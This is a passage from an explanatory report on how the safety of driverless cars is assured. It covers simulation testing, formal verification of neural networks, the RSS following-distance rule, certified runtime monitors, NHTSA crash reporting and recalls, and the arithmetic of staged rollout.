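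This argument is strongest when engineers are looking for faults introduced by an update. A simulator error that affects the old and new versions equally does not spoil the comparison between them, though it would spoil an estimate of the crash rate. The comparison can still mislead if the new version depends more on something the simulator gets wrong, such as flashing lights that look clearer in simulated rain than in real rain. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) says that Waymo runs new software on past drives, which covers far more miles than test vehicles could and has revealed unknown failures and possible regressions.

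Waymo had described this kind of testing for years before its August 2025 release, which still made some stopped cars drive on while school buses were loading. The company has not said publicly why its tests missed the fault. The replayed drives may have included too few loading buses, or the runs may have ended once the car had stopped, and Waymo could easily correct either problem. It would be more serious if the simulated cars had waited where the real ones drove on, because that would also cast doubt on the simulator's other tests that found no fault.

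## What can formal verification prove?

Each run in a simulator tests one combination of speeds, distances and weather, so a car can pass two neighbouring tests and still fail somewhere between them. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, a proof about the equations of a neural network might show that the network gives a warning for every position of another aircraft within a mile. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, either proves the property, finds an input in the range for which it fails (a counterexample) or runs out of time.

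### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)

Each max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose y controls how sharply a car steers, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 3.

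The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, the first unit's output is at most 2. The second unit's output is also at most 2, so y is at most 4.

This bound is sound, which means the real output can never exceed it, but it is loose. The first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, and the second only when x₂ is 1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. When both units are on, x₂ cancels out and y equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, y is also at most 2. The true maximum is therefore 2 and the steering is safe, but a bound of 4 can't prove it.

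Splitting the range of x₂ at zero solves the problem. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so y is at most 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap, so y is again at most 3. The two halves cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Proving a stricter claim takes more splitting. With k equal slices of x₂, the bound is 2 + 2/k, so it takes 200 slices to prove that y never exceeds 2.01. The number of boxes to check grows much faster when there are more inputs to slice. Cutting each of five inputs into ten slices gives 100,000 boxes. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 inputs, and halving the range of each one gives 2^8,112 boxes, a number with 2,442 digits.

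A verifier can instead split the problem into cases, according to whether each unit is on or off. In this network, four cases are enough to prove that y never exceeds 2. But n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so this also becomes impractical in a large network.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. When z is between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is never above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both units with their lines gives

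y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This proves the steering property without splitting, because the lines preserve the fact that both units depend on the same x₂. The best current verifiers combine such bounds with splitting.

### From aircraft warnings to image classifiers

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test for verifiers. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an early prototype of 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The networks used the speeds and courses of two aircraft to advise either a turn or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft could stay on course. Earlier specialised verifiers had handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

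Splitting on every unit could have produced 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by searching for a counterexample. It writes the network as linear equations, adds the condition that the property fails, and looks for a solution with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets units break the ReLU rule at first, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs do not give an answer. If no solution exists, the property holds.

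Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

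| Network | Inputs | Property | Average time limit | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 5 | Suitable advice throughout a range of encounters | 116 seconds | All 186 problems settled |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 150,528 | Same label after small changes to between one and all of the inputs | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 proved |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 8,112 | At least one box still finds the object after small changes | 5 minutes | 66 of 72 proved |
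| Small vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | 3,072 | Same label after small changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 2,700 to 12,288 | Same label after small changes | 8 minutes | None proved, 36 of 45 disproved |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The verifier that won the competition settled several of them in about two seconds each. But the winning verifier's developers had proposed some of the benchmarks, including the YOLO and transformer ones, and every team could tune its verifier to the problems. The results show what experts can achieve on known problems, but an ordinary engineering team with a new network might do worse.

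The traffic-sign result shows that a failed proof can also be useful. Each counterexample is a specific altered image that the network misreads, and engineers can find it before release. These networks had unusually coarse parameters, most of which were restricted to two values to save computing power, so other sign-reading networks may be less fragile.

### How much of the road does an image proof cover?

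VGG16 is within the size range of vision networks in cars, which have millions or billions of parameters, but its input is much smaller. A single high-definition video frame contains about 6.2 million colour values, 41 times as many as VGG16 accepts, and a driverless car combines several cameras with other sensors.

A bigger limitation is that the VGG16 proofs cover only slight alterations of particular photographs. If a verifier proves that a photograph of a school bus keeps its label when every pixel changes by a tiny amount, the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same bus taken a second later.

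Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were around 0.00025 degrees or a hundredth of a millimetre, the distance a car at 45 mph travels in half a millionth of a second.

Researchers can cover a wider range by replacing the camera with a second neural network that draws the images. In one benchmark, this network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other inputs vary the surroundings. The verifier checks whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly throughout a range of these five inputs. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Using a second network makes the range easy to define, but a proof covers only the images that network can draw, so it doesn't apply to fog if the network never draws a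 vehicle in fog.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but the results are still far below what a safety-critical system needs. One such network labelled 84 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the set, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255.

Proof is easier to apply where engineers can write the requirement in numbers. Collins Aerospace supplied neural networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part, because aviation authorities will want such proofs before they approve learned components. One of the properties to check is that the estimate stays within an expected range for given sensor readings. Seven verifiers settled all 62 problems.

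### Proving a rule for following another car

A developer can leave perception aside and try to prove that the car makes safe decisions when it knows where everything is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for this purpose. It turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules, including a minimum distance from the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

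Here v is the driverless car's speed, ρ is its response time and u is the speed of the car ahead. The driverless car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. In the worst case:

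1. The driverless car keeps accelerating for half a second. It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs 21² ÷ 8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop.
3. The car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 20² ÷ 16, or 25 metres.
4. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

If a driverless car starts at least the minimum safe distance behind the car ahead and brakes as required whenever the gap falls to that distance, it can't hit that car. Engineers can prove this without simulating every possible future, because they only have to show that a car that is safe at one moment always has a response that keeps it safe at the next.

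The guarantee holds only if the numbers assumed in the proof are right. If the road is wet and the driverless car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 59 metres. If it keeps a gap of only 40.4 metres and the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the driverless car hits it at about 10.5 metres per second, or 23 mph. The car ahead may also stop more quickly than the proof assumes. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the driverless car needs a gap of about 65 metres, even on a dry road.

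Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to be settled with regulators. Cautious values make the proof apply to more situations but also lengthen the gaps, which can hold up traffic.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a driverless car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot escape if one of the others swerves into it. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes. But some people don't follow the rules, so what counts as a reasonable mistake matters a great deal.

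The planning proof also assumes that the car has measured the distance correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours. The arithmetic is plausible if the subsystems are independent. Two subsystems that each make a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours would both make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure formula, each subsystem needs about 95,000 hours without a dangerous error to demonstrate that rate.

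But 100,000 hours of recordings would probably miss a shared cause of failure, such as snow that blinds both subsystems for one hour in a million.

### Letting a simple controller overrule a complex one

A verified rule is also useful in a car whose main software nobody can verify. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately checked component that overrides the main system when it is about to break a safety condition. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard design called Simplex. The main controller, which may include neural networks, drives the car, while a fallback controller uses only conservative, well-understood methods. The designer works out the states from which the fallback can always keep the car safe, and the monitor switches to the fallback when the car is about to leave those states.

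In the following-distance example, the main controller can take any action while the gap is comfortably above 40.4 metres. When the gap falls to that limit, the monitor switches control to the fallback, which brakes. If the monitor waited until the gap was 20 metres, even a fallback that worked correctly would start braking too late. Engineers therefore have to verify the switching rule as well as the braking, but they don't have to verify the main controller. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

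Verifying only a small safety channel can greatly reduce the work, because proofs about software take so much effort. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code, whose proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Once engineers have verified the channel, an assessor can also count the verification as prior evidence in a Bayesian calculation of how much road testing the car needs.

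However, the monitor in the following-distance example has to know the gap, and a driverless car relies on perception to measure it. Jackson and colleagues argue that a useful monitor must be simple enough to verify, intervene only with good reason, and prevent crashes in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They think a conventional monitor that interprets the sensor data itself cannot meet all three requirements.

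Some of a lidar's laser pulses bounce off snowflakes. If a monitor brakes the car whenever 10 per cent of the pulses come back from nearby, snow could stop the car on an empty road. Raising the threshold avoids this but may make the monitor miss a motorcycle, which blocks only a small part of the view. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles could solve both problems, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

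### How Certified Control works

Certified Control gives the difficult part of this job to the unverified main controller. Before each action, that controller must send the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, sensor readings chosen to support it and, if necessary, an interpretation of those readings. The sensors sign their readings electronically, so the controller can choose which ones to include but can't forge them.

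Suppose the car is on a snowy road. To justify continuing, the main controller selects lidar pulses that passed between the snowflakes and travelled a long way before hitting anything. The monitor checks that the signatures are valid, that the pulses went far enough, and that they cover the path ahead closely enough to leave no room for an obstacle above a certain size. It can do this without recognising snow. If a motorcycle is in the way, no pulses get through that part of the path, so the main controller can't assemble a valid certificate. The monitor then blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

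This works because checking evidence is easier than finding it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Jackson and colleagues tried the design on a model of obstacle detection by lidar, the task they considered manageable. They implemented it on a race car and formally verified the certificate check. They had also designed certificates for lane-keeping but had not yet verified them.

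The proof does not cover the sensors. A signature shows that a reading came from the lidar, not that the reading is correct. If a fault makes the lidar report clear space where a person is standing, the main controller can put those readings in a certificate and the monitor will accept it. This can happen even if the software in both is free of errors, because both rely on the same false readings.

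A second type of sensor can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, could have acted as a separate check. Different types of sensors can still fail together, such as when mud covers all of them.

The certificate also proves only the properties its designers specified. When a school bus stops to let children off, the next lane may be clear, so the lidar readings would support a valid certificate for driving past, even though the law requires the car to wait.

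### When the proof is right and the system is unsafe

The ACAS Xu proof shows that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain dangerous encounters. It does not show that the turn they advise will avoid a collision. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more serious example of how a proof can cover the wrong property. A proof that MCAS always responded to its single sensor as designed would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the crashes.

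The model can also differ from the machine. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network whose output is very close to a limit can behave differently from its equations. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules for such cases. Brakes wear, tyres lose grip and cameras shift slightly in their mounts, and each change can take a car outside the range the proof covers.

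A verifier may contain errors. The competition's organisers deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the 13 verifiers received at least one penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer. One of the eight, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the overall winner proved 123. The extra 77 proofs may be correct, but a false one would be hard to detect because the problems' designers had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

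Perception is hard to verify for a different reason, which is that engineers have no definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Farrell and colleagues cite "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as a requirement that is hard to define formally. A car's perception system might mistake a photograph of a person on the side of a moving bus for someone crossing the road. A formal definition would have to exclude that photograph and include a real person partly hidden by an umbrella.

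Engineers can still prove a conditional result. Suppose they prove that the planning software always waits if perception reports a loading school bus. Illegal passes can then happen only when perception fails or the car doesn't carry out the command. This proof would rule out a planning error like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release. But to show that perception misses fewer than one loading bus in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

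### Is verification catching up?

In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues published an assessment based on a workshop held two years earlier with about 30 people, many of them verification researchers. They found progress in verifying neural networks in isolation, but no established way to turn the results into guarantees about a whole autonomous system. They also asked whether engineers should, for now, keep learned components out of the safety-critical parts of some systems.

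In their roadmap, the participants expect shared benchmarks and standard terminology within ten years, and languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees in 10 to 20 years. They expect certified systems that combine learning with logical reasoning to take more than 20 years. These dates are the participants' judgements, not forecasts from a measured trend.

The competition results from the following month weaken the case for pessimism about scale. Verifiers now finish the ACAS Xu problems within two minutes and can prove some properties of a network with more than 100 million parameters. The results are much weaker evidence against the workshop's other concerns, because the organisers gave every verifier a finished network and a precisely written property. The two reports are compatible, and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University contributed to both.

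AI may also change how fast the tools improve. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the competition. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, compared with the winner's 3,164, and received no penalties. This is good evidence that AI can help write a competitive verifier. Vibecheck could still have undetected errors, though, because the organisers could usually catch a false proof only if another verifier found a counterexample.

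AI-written proofs would be easier to trust if a small, independent program checked every step, because then it wouldn't matter how the AI found them. Such proofs could greatly reduce the cost of projects such as seL4 and make it practical to verify more of a car's planning and braking software. Engineers would still have to decide whether the property being proved was the right one. They would also have to test whether the car recognises, for example, that children are getting off a school bus.

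## What do incident reports record, and what do they leave out?

Some failures appear only after release, and a regulator can act on them only if somebody reports them. In the United States, companies report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA under an order the agency issued in 2021 and has since amended three times. The order binds 106 named companies that make or operate such vehicles, but private owners don't have to report crashes.

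### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers systems that do all the driving, even if an employee supervises them, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A company must report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order defines a crash as physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury.

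| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
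| Less damage, after another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |
| Speeding, passing a red light or a near miss, without contact | No report | No report |

The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day the company hears of it from any source, such as a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified the claim. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation. In August 2025, NHTSA began auditing how promptly Tesla reports crashes (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

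Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the written account of the crash. An outside engineer would want all three to work out why a car failed.

The 2025 amendment removed a one-day deadline for some crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and ended monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report. The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs clearance from the White House budget office to collect the information, and its last three-year clearance dates from March 2023. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, asked for three more years and said that the agency planned to turn the order into a regulation. Companies were still reporting crashes from September 2026.

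### Why the counts are not rates

NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,700 for Level 2 assistance. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes by February 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article written with AI and then edited, gives 22 by July and 43 by November. The total tripled in nine months, but readers cannot tell from it whether the cars became safer or more dangerous, because there may also have been more of them. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that the counts are not adjusted for either.

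Incident reports leave out miles driven, so people use whatever mileage a company has announced. In autumn 2025, Jacobs, in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, divided Tesla's 250,000 miles by four crashes and Waymo's 125 million miles by 1,267. That gave one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla and one per 98,600 for Waymo. With only four crashes, however, Tesla's true figure could plausibly lie between one per 24,000 miles and one per 230,000. Waymo's count was also inflated by years of reporting under rules without the damage threshold, while Tesla's cars carried employees who could prevent crashes, so the comparison can't show which company's software drove better.

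Tesla's safety report of October 2026 gives 3.11 million driverless miles since January, excluding miles with a safety monitor on board. The 43 crash reports include trips with a monitor and go back to 2025, so dividing the crashes by the miles does not give a meaningful crash rate. Tesla also reports no injuries in those 3.11 million miles. These two figures cover the same trips, so if Tesla has counted both correctly, the zero-failure formula puts the injury rate below about one per million miles. Comparing that with human drivers would require the human injury rate on the same streets. The median speed before the 43 crashes was 1 mph, which suggests that many of them happened in slow traffic and car parks.

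### One fault, from crash to recall

Avride, a developer of self-driving software, opened a passenger service in Dallas in December 2025, with an employee in each driver's seat. It reported a series of crashes there and in Austin over the next few months. NHTSA staff watched videos of the crashes and saw Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped ones and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. On 6 May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into 16 crashes, one of which had allegedly caused a minor injury. It gave its reasons in *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026).

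In June, NHTSA asked Avride about these crashes and any similar incidents. In response, Avride's safety team reviewed the crashes again, along with its records of near misses and supervisor takeovers. On 13 August the team concluded that the software could move a car sideways without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane. Six days later Avride recalled all 223 of its vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company had already corrected the fault with three updates, the last of which reached every car on 27 April.

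Sixteen mostly minor crashes led to an investigation and a recall before anyone was badly hurt, which is the purpose of the order. But Avride released a good deal of information late or not at all. It gave NHTSA its records of near misses only when asked. The recall notice, where other developers could read about the fault, came out almost four months after Avride had finished fixing it. The notice gave the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence" in certain unspecified scenarios, which is too vague for an engineer at another company to build a test from. The recall report also does not explain the crashes into stopped vehicles and stationary objects, and it refers to 21 incidents, although NHTSA had counted 16.

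The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports Avride's reply that its incidents have steadily fallen relative to its mileage. This may be true, but the order does not require companies to report the mileage needed to check it.

Other crashes go unreported. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two fatal crashes of Fords with BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford learned of one from a social-media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when NTSB investigators called. It collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set the cars up to send crash data. A manufacturer that monitors its cars closely will therefore tend to report more crashes than one that does not. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles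 to be required to find and report their crashes, but NHTSA has kept the present rule.

Redaction can also hide a repeated failure. Waymo's May 2025 recall concerned crashes into chains and gates. That September, a Tesla robotaxi hit a metal chain in Austin at 6 mph, and another later hit one in Dallas at 5 mph. In the summer of 2026, Tesla stopped redacting its accounts of robotaxi crashes, which let outsiders connect the two. ArenaEV concludes that Tesla's cameras cannot reliably detect thin barriers. Two slow collisions do not prove that, but they would give any developer a reason to test its vehicles against chains. Tesla still withholds its accounts of four September crashes, one of them at 53 mph, involving its Cybercab, a two-seater built without a steering wheel. The Cybercabs that crashed were test versions with a human driver.

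### How the school-zone complaint reached NHTSA

The order doesn't cover a car that speeds past a school without hitting anything. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools while school speed limits are in force. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reports that the petitioner supplied links to three videos on social media. The file lists four incidents. AutoSpies describes these as one complaint to NHTSA and three social-media reports, so the three videos may well show the same events as those three reports. Nobody has reported a crash or an injury.

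NHTSA opened a file on 9 October. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) stresses that the agency is reviewing whether to investigate and has not found that Tesla did anything wrong. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide, until about 21 January 2027, but it took nearly three years to close another petition about Tesla's cars (*Defect Petition Interlock Request*, 2026).

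Videos had already prompted NHTSA to contact Tesla in June 2025, in the first days of the robotaxi service. One showed a car spending ten seconds in a lane for oncoming traffic. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) reports that the passenger who posted it saw no safety problem because no other vehicles were near. Tesla had invited investors and social-media personalities to take those first rides. It later asked NHTSA to keep its answers to the agency's questions about the service confidential, and Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) found that no public version existed. That October, NHTSA listed articles in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes among its sources for a wider inquiry into Tesla's supervised driving software. In Austin, school bus cameras supplied the evidence about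 Waymo.

The agency argues that requiring companies to report near misses would increase their burden, and that it can open investigations based on complaints or press reports. It has done so, and in July 2026 it also warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). But these sources cover only what somebody happens to notice and film. A passenger looking at a phone may not know that a lower speed limit has just come into force outside a school. Tesla has the car's records of speed, place and time, which would show whether the car broke the limit.

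### What aviation does with near misses

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has taken confidential reports since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, remove identifying details, look for hazards and send out warnings. The FAA generally waives the fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

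The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA and cannot fine anybody, investigates accidents. American law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays.

Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to reporting. Engines, training and air traffic control also improved, and regulators made airlines fit instruments that warn pilots when a plane is too close to the ground, partly because of the TWA crash. The reports cannot be used to measure how much reporting helped, because they are voluntary and NASA warns against using them to estimate how often something happens. The Dulles case does show that a near miss can reveal the exact cause of a later accident, and that this knowledge is of little use if it stays in one company.

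The scheme would need changes to work for driverless cars. It protects pilots in return for reporting mistakes that might otherwise stay secret, but a robotaxi company already has a recording of the mistake and decides whether to share it. Protecting a company from penalties would also weaken the incentive to improve safety more than protecting one pilot does, because the company can change its whole fleet. Confidential reporting fits the company's employees better, such as a remote assistant who notices that the cars are sending misleading questions.

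### Medical devices and AI databases

Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days. This duty is broader than the one for cars, because a malfunction counts even if nobody was hurt. Yet the reports often contain too little information to tell whether AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. They judged that the AI might have contributed in 108 of them (25 per cent) and could not tell in another 148 (34 per cent).

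Because 148 cases are unclear, the AI's share could be anywhere from 25 per cent, if it played no part in any of them, to 60 per cent, if it played a part in all of them. The reports do not record how many times clinicians used the devices without trouble, so neither figure is a failure rate.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. This rule will add little to the record on autonomous cars, aircraft and medical devices. Cars and aircraft have their own European safety laws and fall outside it, and medical device providers must report only breaches of fundamental rights under it.

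Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw cases from news stories and volunteers, across every use of AI. They help engineers learn what kinds of failure occur, but they over-represent events that journalists find interesting. Pan and colleagues call for reporting standards that pair each account with data on exposure (how much the system is used), and for registries that publish how many systems are in use and for how many hours or tool calls. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board to investigate failures as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does. The NTSB already investigates driverless car crashes, but only a few of them.

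### Would more reporting be worth it?

Companies object to the cost of reporting. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that all reports take 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours per company. Some companies think two hours is too low for complicated crashes, but even several times as much would be a small expense for a firm that runs a robotaxi fleet. Reporting near misses would take much more time because there are far more of them. If a fleet drove two million miles a week and braked hard once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), it would produce 2,000 events a week, which would take 4,000 hours to report at two hours each. The company could avoid most of that work by sending automatic counts and writing full accounts only for a sample.

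Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold a software design than to withhold the fact that a car drove into a chain. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA responds that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information, but it has promised to keep reviewing what it can release.

The complaint that crash counts spread blame unfairly has more merit. AutoGuide ran a headline about eight Cybercab crashes. In two of the four from the robotaxi service, another vehicle had hit the Cybercab, once while it was stopped in traffic. But publishing less would not correct an unfair impression of blame, because the written accounts showed what the other vehicles had done.

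Congress has considered replacing the order. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee approved in February 2026, would create a national database of automated-vehicle crashes. An early draft included quarterly mileage reports, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). But the bill as introduced would give companies more time to report crashes: 30 days after a crash or 10 days after learning of it, up from five days after learning of it. It would also stop states from demanding the same crash data directly, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, objected in Land Line's *Truckers’ right to repair, AVs on lawmakers’ radar* (2026) that the bill adds no meaningful data beyond collisions and is too vague about mileage. The BUILD America 250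 Act, a five-year surface transport funding bill, has a part on driverless commercial vehicles that would direct the Department of Transportation to formalise the reporting that the existing order requires, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026).

### What a failure rate requires

The Tesla school-zone complaint shows what is missing. Suppose that people have reported k speeding passes, that the fleet drove past active school zones n times, and that a fraction q of speeding passes leads to a report. The estimated rate is

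k ÷ (q × n)

Only k is known, and it is four. NHTSA puts the fleet at about 1,000 cars, but independent counts in June had found only a few dozen in service, and the agency's estimate may include cars that Tesla had registered but was not using. If each car passed two active school zones a day for 20 school days, the rate could be any of these:

| Cars in service | Every speeding pass reported | One speeding pass in 100 reported |
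|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 |

The same four complaints fit a fleet that almost never speeds past schools and one that does so all the time.

Tesla could replace both guesses with data from its cars. A usable report would define a failure, for example as exceeding an active school-zone speed limit by more than 5 mph. It would then count passes through active zones and failures among them, using logs from the same cars over the same weeks. It would separate the results by software version, city and whether a monitor was on board. An auditor would need to check a sample of the logs, because a car that misses the sign may not record a violation. If the report showed four failures in 40,000 passes, the rate would be one in 10,000, with a 95 per cent interval from about one in 37,000 to one in 3,900.

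## Does staged rollout limit the harm from unknown failures?

Failures can be reported only after they happen, and staged rollout is meant to keep them few. A company releases its system in steps, and expands the operating domain or the fleet only after gathering specified evidence. The expected number of harmful events in a stage is the failure rate times the exposure, so a short first stage can keep harm low even if the failure rate is high and unknown.

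A growing fleet can have more accidents even as its crash rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although the fleet's crash rate per million miles is falling.

### How large can the next stage be?

Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash. By the zero-failure formula, the 95 per cent upper limit on its serious-crash rate is 3 per 10 million miles. If the true rate is that high, a second stage of 10 million miles would produce three serious crashes on average. A regulator who wants the expected number to stay at or below 0.3 can therefore allow only

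0.3 ÷ (3 per 10 million miles) = 1 million miles.

If that stage also has no failures, the total is 11 million miles and the next stage can be 1.1 million miles. Each stage adds a tenth to the total, so the fleet needs 25 stages to get from 10 million miles to 100 million.

Staged rollout limits how many times a failure repeats before engineers stop the cars. If a car has a true rate of 3 serious crashes per 10 million miles, and engineers need two weeks after the first crash to find the cause and stop the cars, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will have 1.2 more crashes on average in that time. A fleet a tenth of the size will have 0.12. Staging doesn't change the average distance driven before the first crash, which is about 3.3 million miles whether the fleet takes a week or a year to cover it. Staging also only limits repeats if somebody is looking for failures and can stop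 the fleet.

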